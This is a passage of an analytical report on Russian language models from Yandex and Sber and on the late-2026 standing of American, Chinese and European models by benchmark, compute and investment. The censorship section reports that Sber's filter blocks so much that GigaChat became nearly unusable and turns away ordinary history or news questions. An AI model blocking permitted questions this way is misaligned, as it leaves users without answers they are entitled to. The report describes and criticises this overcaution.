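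The parent kept a data centre in Finland, a cloud-computing business and about 1,300 employees. It renamed itself Nebius and runs AI data centres from its headquarters in Amsterdam. Nvidia invested in Nebius in December 2024, and in September 2025 Microsoft agreed to rent computing power from it for $17.4 billion. Some of the people who built Yandex's infrastructure therefore have plenty of new chips but use them for American customers. By the headquarters rule, Nebius counts as Dutch and Yandex now counts as Russian.

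### YandexGPT and GigaChat

Both firms responded to ChatGPT in the spring of 2023. Sber opened its chatbot, GigaChat, to invited testers in April. In May, Yandex added a new model, YandexGPT, to Alice and called itself the world's first company to put a next-generation language model into a virtual assistant. Users had to say "Alice, let's get creative!" to reach it, and Yandex warned that it might make factual errors. Alice already ran on smart speakers, televisions and phones, so Yandex had an existing audience for the model. By 2024 it was selling a stronger version, Alice Pro. Yandex (2024) advertised it to journalists and marketers, and also as a "virtual nanny" that reminds children to brush their teeth.

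Serious Russian work on language models began before ChatGPT, as ruGPT-3 and YaLM 100B show, although Mironenko dates it to this later period. ChatGPT changed how much the two firms spent and how openly they released their models. Sber greatly increased its spending, according to two of The Bell's sources, and Yandex released no weights for a large language model between YaLM and February 2025. The table shows how both firms alternated between open and closed models.

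| Date | Model | Developer | Total parameters | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2020 | ruGPT-3 | Sber | Up to 1.3 billion | Open weights |
| June 2022 | YaLM 100B | Yandex | 100 billion | Open weights, Apache 2.0 |
| May 2023 | YandexGPT | Yandex | Undisclosed | Closed |
| July 2023 | ruGPT-3.5 | Sber | 13 billion | Open weights, MIT |
| December 2024 | GigaChat-20B-A3B | Sber | 20 billion | Open weights, MIT |
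| February 2025 | YandexGPT 5 Pro | Yandex | Undisclosed | Closed |
| February 2025 | YandexGPT 5 Lite | Yandex | 8 billion | Open weights, limit on use |
| October 2025 | Alice AI LLM | Yandex | 235 billion | Closed |
| November 2025 | GigaChat 3 Ultra | Sber | 702 billion | Open weights, MIT |
| 2026 | GigaChat 3.5 Ultra | Sber | 432 billion | Open weights |
| September 2026 | Alice AI Foundation | Yandex | 80 billion | Open weights, Apache 2.0 |

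www1.ru's *Yandex Unveils New AI Model* (2025) reported that the limit on YandexGPT 5 Lite is 10 million output tokens a month. That is enough for about 20,000 answers of 500 tokens each, which would suit a research project or a small company but not a popular app. Unlike Meta's threshold of 700 million users, the limit could affect almost any successful product.

Sber kept its best models closed until late 2025, then released the weights of some very large ones. *GigaChat 3.1 Ultra*, the model card for an updated version, lists 702 billion parameters, of which 36 billion are active for each token. DeepSeek-V3 is similar in size, with 671 billion parameters and 37 billion active. If Sber used roughly as much training text as DeepSeek, it also needed roughly as much compute, about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which would make this the largest Russian training run known in any detail.

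For version 3.5, Sber cut the total number of parameters by almost 40%. At 8 bits per parameter, the weights take up 432 gigabytes, so they fit on one standard server with eight H100s. Sber also published the untuned base model and checkpoints from partway through training, which few developers do. The checkpoints let researchers study how a model changes as it learns.

### Chinese weights and "sovereign" models

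*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), Yandex's technical report on its latest open model, states that Alice AI LLM began as Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B and that Yandex continued the training on "several trillion tokens". Alibaba had trained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion tokens. Even if Yandex added five trillion, Alibaba would still have done almost nine tenths of the training computation.

Alibaba released Qwen3 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits this. Other Russian companies have also built on Qwen3. The classified-advertising company Avito based its avibe model on Qwen3-8B and gave it a new list of tokens better suited to Russian, according to *AvitoTech/avibe* (2025). The online bank T-Bank built T-pro 2.0 on Qwen3. Sber says it trained GigaChat 3 from scratch, though the model uses multi-head latent attention, the memory-saving method that DeepSeek introduced in V2.

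Russian officials and companies nevertheless call many of these models "sovereign". Alexander Vedyakhin, a senior Sber executive, said that members of the AI Alliance, an association of Russian technology firms, are the main foundation of the country's sovereign AI. His first example was Yandex's Alice AI family, which includes Alice AI LLM. For a model that began as Qwen, "sovereign" can only mean that a Russian company holds the weights, runs them on its own servers and decides how the model behaves. This control has practical value because Alibaba cannot switch off Alice AI LLM as Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 in June. But it is little evidence that Russian firms could have built the model alone.

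Yandex makes a stronger claim for Alice AI Foundation. The newspaper Izvestia reported that Yandex had trained it from scratch, without any foreign third-party components, and presented it as fully sovereign, according to Sputnik's *俄Yandex互联网公司开发出大语言模型Alice AI Foundation LLM* (2026). The claim holds for the weights, which started as random numbers, but for little else. The technical report credits Moonshot for two main parts of the architecture and DeepSeek for the way the model distributes tokens among its experts. Yandex started its experiments from an Alibaba design, Qwen3-Next, and its training software uses CUDA, which runs on Nvidia chips. Nearly every developer borrows published methods, and Yandex borrowed these openly. But it also needed foreign chips, which are much harder to replace than foreign weights.

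### Alice AI Foundation

Yandex released Alice AI Foundation in September 2026, after about six months of work. It is a base model, not yet trained to act as an assistant. Yandex is using it to test ideas for the reasoning model that will later power Alice.

The model has 80 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active for each token. Each mixture-of-experts layer has 512 specialised experts, of which each token uses ten, plus one expert that all tokens share. Three quarters of the attention layers use Kimi Delta Attention, a method from Moonshot. Ordinary attention needs more memory as the text gets longer, while Kimi Delta Attention keeps a record of fixed size. For each new token, it compares the new value with the one already stored under that token's key and writes only the difference to the record. Every fourth layer uses ordinary attention, which can access any earlier token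 directly.

Training had four stages:

| Stage | Tokens | Longest text the model handled (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| General training | 17.5 trillion | 8,192 |
| First extension to longer texts | 50 billion | 32,768 |
| Second extension | 240 billion | 262,144 |
| Reasoning and use of tools | 280 billion | 131,072 |

Much of the technical report covers finding and preparing Russian text, where Yandex has an advantage because it runs a search engine. Yandex noticed that a small model with access to search answered factual questions better than a larger model without it. The facts were evidently online, so Yandex checked whether its training data included the useful pages and found that more than 60% were missing. It had left some out when it first selected its sources, and its quality filters had removed others. Yandex then doubled the raw collection and trained better filters.

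It also found that a model learns a fact more reliably from varied wording than from repetition. In a small experiment, a model that saw the same encyclopedia pages repeatedly scored 59.5% on questions about them. Adding rewritten versions and question-and-answer pairs raised the score by 6.9 points. In one rewrite, a riverboat guide tells tourists when Peter I founded Saint Petersburg. Legal text needed special attention because an earlier model, given the number of an article of Russian law, reproduced the article correctly only 6% of the time. The legal web pages in the collection also dealt mostly with criminal and international law, while Alice's users asked about everyday matters such as administrative rules.

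Yandex published the learning rates, batch sizes and several failed experiments for Alice AI Foundation, as well as two new tests of Russian factual knowledge. It did not release the training text or disclose the cost, and the technical report does not include the number of chips. The model is therefore open-weight with unusually good documentation, but not open-source by the Open Source Initiative's definition.

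### GPT-3's compute, six years later

The four stages add up to about 18 trillion tokens, so the training compute was

6 × 3 billion × 18 trillion ≈ 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP.

Training GPT-3 took almost exactly the same amount of compute, 3.14 × 10^23 floating-point operations. That is about a tenth of the figure for DeepSeek-V3, less than a hundredth of the figure for Llama 3.1 405B, and less than half of what Yandex used for YandexGPT 5 Lite. YandexGPT 5 Lite has only 8 billion parameters, but they are all active, and Yandex trained it on more than 15 trillion tokens, according to systems-analysis.ru's *YandexGPT (language model)*.

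Some Russian press reports got the number of active parameters wrong. The news site CNews (2026) first described all 80 billion as active, then gave the correct figure of 3 billion in the next sentence. An estimate based on 80 billion would put the compute at 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 27 times too high and well above DeepSeek-V3's. Darth Sahara (2026) made a smaller mistake in *Яндекс открыл 80-миллиардную языковую модель, обученную с нуля*, with a headline that gave the model half as many active parameters as its DeepSeek and Nvidia rivals. It has about a quarter as many, since the rivals have 13 and 12 billion.

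Alice AI Foundation is far more capable than GPT-3 despite the equal compute. GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU, while Alice AI Foundation scored 66.8% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version with up to ten possible answers to each question, though it was allowed to reason first. The Chinchilla formula gives no reason to expect a large gain just from using the compute on a smaller model and 60 times as much text. For plain models, it predicts a loss of 2.00 with GPT-3's parameters and tokens, and 2.01 with 3 billion parameters and 18 trillion tokens. The losses are similar because GPT-3 had too little text for its size, while a 3-billion-parameter model would be too small for so much text. These figures are only a rough guide, since they apply the formula well beyond the models that Hoffmann and colleagues trained.

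Better methods explain more. The mixture-of-experts design gives the model another 77 billion parameters in which to store knowledge, with almost no extra computation. Yandex also used Muon, a newer method for adjusting the weights. In earlier research, Muon needed only about half as much compute as the standard method to reach similar results.

Yandex measured some of these effects by training four versions of the model on 2 trillion tokens each, adding one change at a time. The average score rose from 63.0% to 67.0% with the new data, to 68.6% with the new architecture and to 69.1% with better training settings. The first version already used a modern design, so the gain over GPT-3's methods must be much larger.

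The last stage of training used only 1.5% of the tokens but made the biggest difference to mathematics. Its data was mostly worked solutions and records of models using tools. OpenAI had nothing like this material in 2020, because no model could have written it then. Before this stage, the model could solve a third of the AIME 2026 problems at least once in 32 attempts. Afterwards it could solve 96.7%.

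The figure of 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP understates the compute used to build the model, because other models wrote much of its training data and the formula does not count the compute they used. For one mathematics dataset, Yandex had models write eight solutions to each of 29 million problems and kept about a million problems on which at least half of the solutions agreed. Yandex does not name most of these models.

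### Comparisons with American and Chinese models

The table gives some of Yandex's results against other open base models. For each test the figures are percentages.

| | Alice AI Foundation | Qwen3.5-35B (Alibaba) | Nemotron 3 Super (Nvidia) | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total and active parameters (billions) | 80 and 3 | 35 and 3 | 120 and 12 | 284 and 13 |
| HardMultiQA (Russian facts) | 67.9 | 47.2 | 54.5 | 65.4 |
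| ExpertFactsQA (Russian law) | 49.6 | 27.9 | 24.3 | 40.5 |
| TriviaQA (facts in English) | 79.0 | 71.4 | 89.8 | 89.4 |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions in English) | 66.8 | 63.2 | 69.9 | 66.5 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 91.1 | 81.9 | 84.8 | 80.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.5 | 50.4 | 50.4 | 38.1 |

The model is very good for one that uses so little computation per token. It is best at Russian facts and law, and clearly behind the two larger models on English facts. Yandex wrote the Russian tests itself, partly from questions people had asked Alice, so they reflect what its own users want to know. Yandex took some precautions, such as removing training text that overlapped with its educational tests, and released HardMultiQA, which lets anyone repeat the comparison. The bigger limitation is that none of the rival models was near the frontier in September 2026. The full DeepSeek V4, for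 example, is more than five times the size of the Flash version used in the comparison.

Sber's own comparison puts its finished chatbot slightly behind DeepSeek V3.2. The model card *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra* reports an average score of 60.1, against 61.0 for DeepSeek. GigaChat did better on two Russian tests, scoring 67.3 to 61.7 on MERA and 81.0 to 78.3 on RuBQ, but scored only 13.5 to DeepSeek's 29.2 on the command-line test Terminal-Bench 2. DeepSeek V3.2 dates from 2025, and V4 was already out, since Sber used a version of it elsewhere in the card. GigaChat repaired 42.6% of the software faults in SWE-bench Verified, about what DeepSeek reported for V3 in December 2024 with different supporting software. By Sber's figures, its flagship open model is more than a year behind China's at this kind of work.

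In May 2026 Yandex launched Alice AI LLM Flash, a closed model for business customers, and said that it beat OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini in 56% of cases, and in 73% of conversations. GPT-5.4 mini was a small, cheap model, so the comparison doesn't show how Flash performs against OpenAI's best. *Yandex challenges GPT* (2026), published by www1.ru, describes the model in its headline as five times cheaper than its Western rivals, but the saving of almost five times in the article is relative to "previous solutions".

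Outside assessments are scarce. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 417*, reviewed a paper on the GigaChat family in June 2025 and called the models "not very good". He found that the open models scored significantly worse than their foreign rivals, doubted the results for the closed ones, and concluded that the contest was between the United States and China. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, but he relied on Sber's published scores, which anyone could check. Sber's models have improved a great deal since then. GigaChat 3.1 fixed 8.6% of the faults in SWE-bench Verified, and version 3.5 fixed about five times as many.

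YandexGPT 5 Lite came first in an independent study of a task that few American or Chinese firms care about. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026) compared small models after further training on Bashkir, a Turkic language spoken mainly in the Russian republic of Bashkortostan. Yandex's lead over the French Mistral-7B and Microsoft's Phi-3-mini was small enough to be chance. YandexGPT 5 Lite needed 3.8 tokens for an average Bashkir word, while GPT-2 needed 7.8. Using fewer tokens per word lets a model fit more text into its memory and write faster. The study also credits grammatical features that Russian shares with Bashkir, but this is doubtful because the two languages build words quite differently. Their shared Cyrillic alphabet is a simpler explanation.

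### Censorship

Russian chatbots avoid the war in Ukraine, gay rights and criticism of Vladimir Putin, according to Mironenko. Since March 2022, spreading what the authorities regard as false information about the army has been punishable by up to 15 years in prison, and in 2023 the Supreme Court banned the "international LGBT movement" as extremist. Developers therefore have good reason to block too much. Mironenko reported that Sber runs a separate censorship model, so strict that it made GigaChat "simply unusable". This description is surely exaggerated and predates the latest versions, but a filter that blocks anything close to politics will also block ordinary questions about history or the news.

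The weights do not include a separate filter. Someone who downloads GigaChat gets any tendency to avoid questions that the model learned in training, but can train much of it away. Alice AI Foundation has not been trained as a chatbot, but censorship could still affect it through its training data. Yandex chose many of the pages in that data from its own search results, and Russian law requires search engines to leave out sites that the state has blocked. Yandex's published tests do not measure this effect.

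### The case for national models

Every developer and expert who spoke to The Bell thought Russia was lagging. Valery Babushkin, the author of a machine learning textbook, put the gap at "about a generation and a half" and expected it to grow because high interest rates made large investments too expensive. Later evidence mostly supports his estimate of the gap's size. GigaChat 3.5 trails the Chinese models it resembles, and Alice AI Foundation used about a three-hundredth of the compute at which China now proposes to require export licences. It is less clear whether the gap is growing, because Yandex and Sber both improved quickly in 2026 by adopting methods that Chinese laboratories had published.

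A country may not need frontier models to have useful ones. Most questions to an assistant don't involve difficult mathematics, and a Russian user who asks about a traffic fine needs accurate answers about Russian law. Alice AI Foundation answered more legal questions correctly than DeepSeek-V4-Flash while using less than a quarter of the computation per token, which matters to a company that cannot easily buy more chips. But it led a Chinese model not specialised for Russian by only 2.5 points on general Russian facts. Larger general models will probably close that gap, and the lasting advantage of a national model may be its lower price.

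Companies can also get a Russian-speaking model more cheaply by training Chinese weights further, as Avito, T-Bank and Yandex itself have done. Sputnik carried a report in August 2026 that Russian companies were using Chinese models more. As long as Alibaba and its competitors keep releasing good weights, training from scratch is hard to justify on cost alone.

It makes more sense as insurance. Alibaba withheld the weights of Qwen4-Max in November, and the draft Chinese rules would give officials a way to stop later releases. If new Chinese weights were no longer available, Yandex and Sber could keep building their own models, though they would still depend on Nvidia chips that they cannot legally buy.

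## Which firms and countries lead in December 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have the most capable models on sale in December 2026, and the Chinese firm Moonshot makes the most capable one that anyone can download. Most of the evidence supports this. Estimates of how far China is behind range from three to nine months, largely because testers give the models different tasks.

### The strongest closed models

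Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, has the top score on the Artificial Analysis index at 65 points, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. The scores for the other closed models in the table come from the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, published on 17 November 2026. Kimi's score dates from 27 October.

| Model | Developer | Weights | Score |
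|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | Closed | 65 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | Closed | 62 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | Closed | 60 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | Closed | 59 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | Closed | 57 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | Open | 46 |

These positions change quickly. Opus 5.5 led the index on 27 October and was fourth three weeks later.

Fable 5.2 is also the most expensive of the 73 models whose costs Artificial Analysis compares. It averages $26.54 and 44 minutes per task on the index. GPT-6.2 Sol scores eight points lower, but it matches OpenAI's previous flagship, GPT-6 Astra, at about 15% of the cost per task.

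Artificial Analysis also lists the models that no rival beats on both score and cost. In mid-November, most of the models on the list were OpenAI's, and the rest were Anthropic's and Meta's. No Chinese model was on the list, despite Chinese firms' reputation for low prices. Part of the reason may be that some Chinese models, including Kimi K3, use many tokens per task, which offsets a low price per token.

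Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, rank a different model first, GPT-6.2 Astra, although they found it bad at software engineering. Their benchmark, from the chip-industry analysts SemiAnalysis, has 206 tasks in 11 fields where they expect AI to be most valuable, including chip design, finance, law and AI research. They deliberately left out fields such as government and real estate. The ranking probably differs from the Artificial Analysis index partly because software engineering is only one of the 11 fields, whereas coding makes up a quarter of that index.

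### The strongest open-weight models

Moonshot presented Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and published the weights on 4 November. The model is Kimi K3 with further training. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) gives the model's size as 3 trillion parameters, probably rounded from K3's 2.8 trillion.

On 24 October Franzen reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro had overtaken GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index. Three days later Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 and GPT-6 Astra 57. Neither model had changed, but Artificial Analysis (2026) had introduced version 5 of the index, with a new mix of tests. The switch widened the gap between the best closed model and the best open-weight model from 3 points to 12.

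In version 5, tests with private questions or unpublished answers make up 60% of the index. Developers cannot train their models on private questions, even by accident. But Artificial Analysis also changed what it tests. One new benchmark judges a coding agent by whether a software project's maintainers would accept its changes, and another consists of 70 scientific research tasks that an agent carries out on a computer. The tests became more secret and more difficult at the same time, so it is unclear from the wider gap which change hurt the open models more.

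DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 led the models whose weights were public by late October. The phone maker Xiaomi also has a strong model, MiMo-V2.6-Pro. The best American open-weight model is Amazon's Ergo, which came out on 1 December and overtook Meta's Muse Spark Open. Alibaba's newest flagship, Qwen4-Max, is closed, so a ranking of open-weight models no longer covers all of China's best models.

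### Measuring the gap in days

A 12-point gap is hard to picture, and it can change when a new version of the index comes out. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap in days instead, using the Progress Index, which Artificial Analysis designed to compare models from different years on one scale. An open-weight model's release lag is the number of days from when a closed model with an equal or higher score first became publicly available to when the open-weight model's weights were released.

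On 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 led the closed models with a score of 368. The table gives the results for the two leading open-weight models. The dates in the third column are calculated from Raschka's day counts.

| Model | Score | First closed model at that level | Lag when the weights came out | Lag on 3 December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 337 | Claude Fable 5.1, 1 September | 64 days | 93 days |
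| Amazon Ergo | 323 | Claude Fable 5, 9 June | 175 days | 177 days |

Kimi has two lags because Raschka measured to two different dates. Moonshot published the weights 64 days after Anthropic released Fable 5.1, which is how long Moonshot took to catch up. By 3 December, the level that Kimi had reached was 93 days old. This second lag measures how dated the best downloadable model was on that date, and it grows by a day every day until someone releases a better one.

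Only the first number can be fairly compared with earlier releases. Raschka gives lags of 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3, so Kimi K3.1 Pro had the shortest lag of the four. The Llama figure depends heavily on the choice of scale. In Meta's own tests, the model was roughly as good as GPT-4, which was then 16 months old. But the Progress Index evidently places it well above the original GPT-4, since OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, exactly 71 days before Llama's release.

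Closed models improve in steps, so a difference of a point or two in score can move the start date for measuring an open model's lag by weeks. The start date for Ergo is also debatable, because Anthropic had to switch off Fable 5 within days of its launch and brought it back around the start of July. Counting from its return would cut Ergo's lag to about five months.

Unreleased models matter more, because they can only lengthen the gap between what the leading firms have and what the public can download. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier in private, and Anthropic probably did. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* describes Fable 5 as a public version of Mythos with heavy safeguards, and selected American organisations had Mythos in April. If Mythos was at least as capable as Fable 5, Ergo trailed the best closed models by seven to eight months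 when it came out, not by less than six. Moonshot and Amazon also have unreleased models, but these don't narrow the gap because nobody can download them.

### What a gap of 2.7% means

The most widely quoted comparison of the two countries is much more favorable to China. Stanford HAI found that the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7% in March 2026, based on ratings from the voting site Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena). Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a rating of 1,503, and Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, from TikTok's owner ByteDance, had 1,464. The 39-point difference is 2.7% of the Chinese model's rating.

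On Arena's scale, a difference of d points translates into an expected share of wins:

share of wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

For d = 39 the result is 0.556. Claude therefore has a small but real lead, and visitors should prefer its answer to ByteDance's in about 56% of votes, leaving ties aside.

The percentage means little, because the formula uses only differences between ratings and the zero point is arbitrary. If Arena subtracted 1,000 points from every model's rating, Claude would still win 56% of the votes, but its lead would rise from 2.7% to 8.4%. Stanford HAI reports the same 49-point gap between the best closed and best open-weight models as 3.3% in one place and 3.4% in another, apparently because it divided once by the higher rating and once by the lower. The table converts some of the gaps it lists into votes.

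| Comparison | Gap in points | Share of decisive votes for the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Best closed and best open-weight model, May 2023 | 174 | 73% |
| Best closed and best open-weight model, August 2024 | 7 | 51% |
| Best American and best Chinese model, February 2025 | 5 | 51% |
| Best American and best Chinese model, March 2026 | 39 | 56% |
| Best closed and best open-weight model, March 2026 | 49 | 57% |

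The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) added to the confusion by reporting that the gap had fallen to 2.7% from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in 2023. The older figures are differences in the share of test questions that models answered correctly, so the 2.7% can't be subtracted from them. In *Inside the AI Index*, Stanford's own summary, Lynch (2026) wrote that China appeared to have "nearly erased" the American lead, but a 56% win rate doesn't support a claim that strong.

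Arena ratings can also mislead because developers can tune a model to the site. In a 2025 analysis cited by Stanford HAI, Singh and colleagues argued that developers may gain an advantage by testing variants privately and by having more of the site's voting data than their rivals. Critics accused Meta of using specially tuned variants of Llama 4 to improve its position, though Meta disputed claims about how it had prepared the model for tests.

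### Estimates of four, eight and nine months

The US government's tests show a much larger gap. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department, compares Chinese models with American ones. In November 2025 CAISI (2025) called Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release, though still behind the leading American models. In May 2026 CAISI (2026) concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier.

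CAISI's method resembles that of the Epoch Capabilities Index, except that CAISI assumes every task separates strong models from weak ones equally well. For its timeline, CAISI used 16 benchmarks and 35 models and gave equal weight to five fields. It converted the capabilities to a scale on which a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten.

GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 on this scale, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over V4 Pro means that its odds of solving a task are about 14 times as high, so it should solve 93% of tasks that V4 Pro would solve half the time. V4 Pro's score was closest to that of GPT-5, then eight months old. DeepSeek's own tests had put V4 Pro level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, then about two months old.

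The two sets of results differ because the developers and CAISI chose different tests.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 100% | 97% | 3 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 96% | 90% | 6 |
| SWE-bench Verified (faults in real software) | 81% | 74% | 7 |
| ARC-AGI-2, non-public questions (abstract puzzles) | 79% | 46% | 33 |
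| PortBench, non-public (translating programs between languages) | 78% | 44% | 34 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 71% | 32% | 39 |

The first three tests are well known, and GPT-5.5 is already close to the maximum score on two of them, so they cannot show much of a gap. The gap is large on both non-public tests, and a large gap also appeared when Artificial Analysis switched to more private questions. But the largest gap is on hacking challenges that CAISI took from a university's training platform, so hidden questions do not fully explain the difference. DeepSeek's model also seems weaker at long, difficult tasks.

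CAISI is part of a government that wants American firms to win, which is a reason to check its work. It chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond, which makes a biased selection or a faulty set-up less likely. It also reported results that favoured DeepSeek, including that V4 Pro was cheaper than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. An earlier CAISI evaluation had found DeepSeek's models worse than American ones on both cost and performance.

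CAISI and Britain's AISI jointly tested Kimi K3 in July, but only on cyberattacks. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, while the best American models reached 28.5, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a test on 41 flaws in a browser component, Kimi never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the best American models did so on an average of 20. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not get the same performance from them.

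AISI's estimate that open-weight models trail by four to seven months on cyber tasks comes mainly from shorter exercises. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that on 70 tests of narrow skills, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 came closest to Claude Opus 4.6, which was 4.3 months older. The gap was somewhat longer in multi-step simulated attacks. Through most of 2025 AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months, so open models were catching up.

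The four-month estimate comes from Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* says that version 1.1 of Mozilla's report on open AI, published on 15 September, put the gap between open and closed models at 4.4 months, in line with Epoch AI's estimate of four months. Mozilla used data from METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks a model can complete by the time they take a skilled person. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer described the report as partly advocacy, but Epoch AI does not campaign for them.

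The figure of nine months has the weakest support. According to the headline of *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026), published by Tom's Hardware on 27 November, Chinese models may fall behind "by up to nine months". Ahmed blames export controls, immature Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation. Nine months is the upper end of a range, and perhaps a forecast, so it should not count as a measurement of the present gap.

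| Estimate | Source | Models compared | Basis | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Raschka | Open and closed | Progress Index | December 2026 |
| 4.4 months | Mozilla | Open and closed | Length of tasks | September 2026 |
| 4 to 7 months | AISI | Open and closed | Cyber tests | July 2026 |
| About 8 months | CAISI | Chinese and American | Tests in five fields, some non-public | May 2026 |
| Up to 9 months | Ahmed | Chinese and their competitors | Upper end of a range | November 2026 |

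China's estimated lag fell from eight months in May to three in December. Moonshot's two strong releases must account for some of the change, but Raschka and CAISI also used different tests, so the estimates do not show that China closed most of the gap. Until CAISI publishes results for Kimi K3.1 Pro across all five fields, three months is a reasonable figure for familiar tasks and probably too low for long or unfamiliar ones.

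### Models, money and chips

The American lead looks small or enormous depending on what one counts.

| Measure | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models in 2025 | 50 | 30 | 1.7 |
| Share of new AI compute since 2022 | 72% | About 10% | 7 |
| Private investment in AI in 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | 23 |

Using revised figures for earlier years, Stanford HAI found that the number of new notable models fell in 2025 in every major region. The Next Web wrongly reported that China's count had doubled from 15 the year before while the American count grew modestly, probably because it compared two editions of the AI Index. Epoch AI keeps adding older models to the database behind the count, so each edition revises earlier years. China does better in published research, with 41 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024, up from 33 in 2021.

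The investment figures exaggerate the difference. As Lynch notes, they omit China's government guidance funds, which invested an estimated $912 billion between 2000 and 2023, though in many industries besides AI. The figures also omit much of what established companies such as Alibaba and Google spend on AI from their own revenue. But US firms also lead in income. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together.

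Computing power is the more serious constraint for China. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips by the end of 2025, roughly a third of all the AI compute in the country. That implies a Chinese total of about 2 million H100 equivalents, or about 12% of the 17.1 million that Stanford HAI estimates for the world, which is close to China's share in the table. If American officials stopped the smuggling, China would have to replace those chips with its own or rent more capacity abroad.

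Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, cannot fill that gap soon. Epoch AI expects it to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and thinks the share could drop to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory chips. The share could fall even if Huawei's production rises, because Nvidia is growing too. Epoch AI also puts the computing capacity of Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia at about 7% of that of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

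American firms have seven times as much compute as Chinese firms but lead them by only months. Chinese laboratories have used their chips efficiently and learned from published research, and American firms say the Chinese laboratories have also learned from the output of American models. The shortage of chips still matters, because laboratories also need them to run experiments and serve customers. Rhodium Group notes that China's leading developers have repeatedly named access to compute as a main limit on competing at the frontier.

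Rhodium Group thinks model rankings give a misleading picture of the contest. It divides digital technology into eight layers, from raw materials to applications, and argues that China is concentrating on spreading cheap, nearly frontier-level models through industry. China's August 2025 plan to spread AI through the economy aims for AI agents, applications and devices to exceed 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030, though Rhodium Group calls the targets vague. China is strong in the materials, batteries and devices that robots need, while the United States relies on allies for much of its chip supply. This is a fair criticism of rankings as a guide to economic power, but it has little bearing on who builds the best language models.

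### Three American firms and a Chinese crowd

Gul (2026) writes in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that only three American companies compete at the very top, while dozens of Chinese companies produce competitive models. Besides DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu, Gul names Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei, iFlytek, SenseTime, StepFun, Baichuan, MiniMax, Xiaomi and Meituan. Within a year of its first MiMo model, Xiaomi accounted for nearly a fifth of the tokens on OpenRouter. Gul dates Meituan's entry to June 2026, but the company had released LongCat-Flash nine months earlier.

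Gul sees China's having several strong firms as a strength, since the country can remain competitive if one or two of them have setbacks. Different firms may also lead in different areas, as ByteDance does in generating video. The United States experienced the risk of relying on fewer firms in June, when a single government order took Anthropic's best public model off the market.

However, a few organisations produce most of China's notable models, as in the United States. In 2025, the top three American organisations were OpenAI with 19, Google with 12 and Anthropic with 7, together accounting for 38 of the country's 50 notable models, or about three quarters. In China, Alibaba had 11, DeepSeek 4 and Tsinghua University 4, together accounting for 19 of 30, or almost two thirds. Most of the other companies Gul names had few notable models or none.

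Having many developers is also a disadvantage when chips are scarce. If a dozen firms share a tenth of the world's new AI compute, few of them can do a training run as large as those of the American leaders. Competition may partly offset this by pushing each firm to be more efficient, and open weights let the firms build on one another's work.

### Europe and Russia

Europe's position also depends on the measure. Mistral Large 4 scores 26.0 on the Artificial Analysis index, 39 points below Claude Fable 5.2 and 20 below Kimi K3.1 Pro. On Arena, however, Mistral's best model was rated 1,416 in March, only eight points below DeepSeek's. By the formula above, Anthropic's model would win 62% of decisive votes against Mistral's. Mistral therefore appears to be good at answering everyday questions but far behind on difficult science and long coding tasks.

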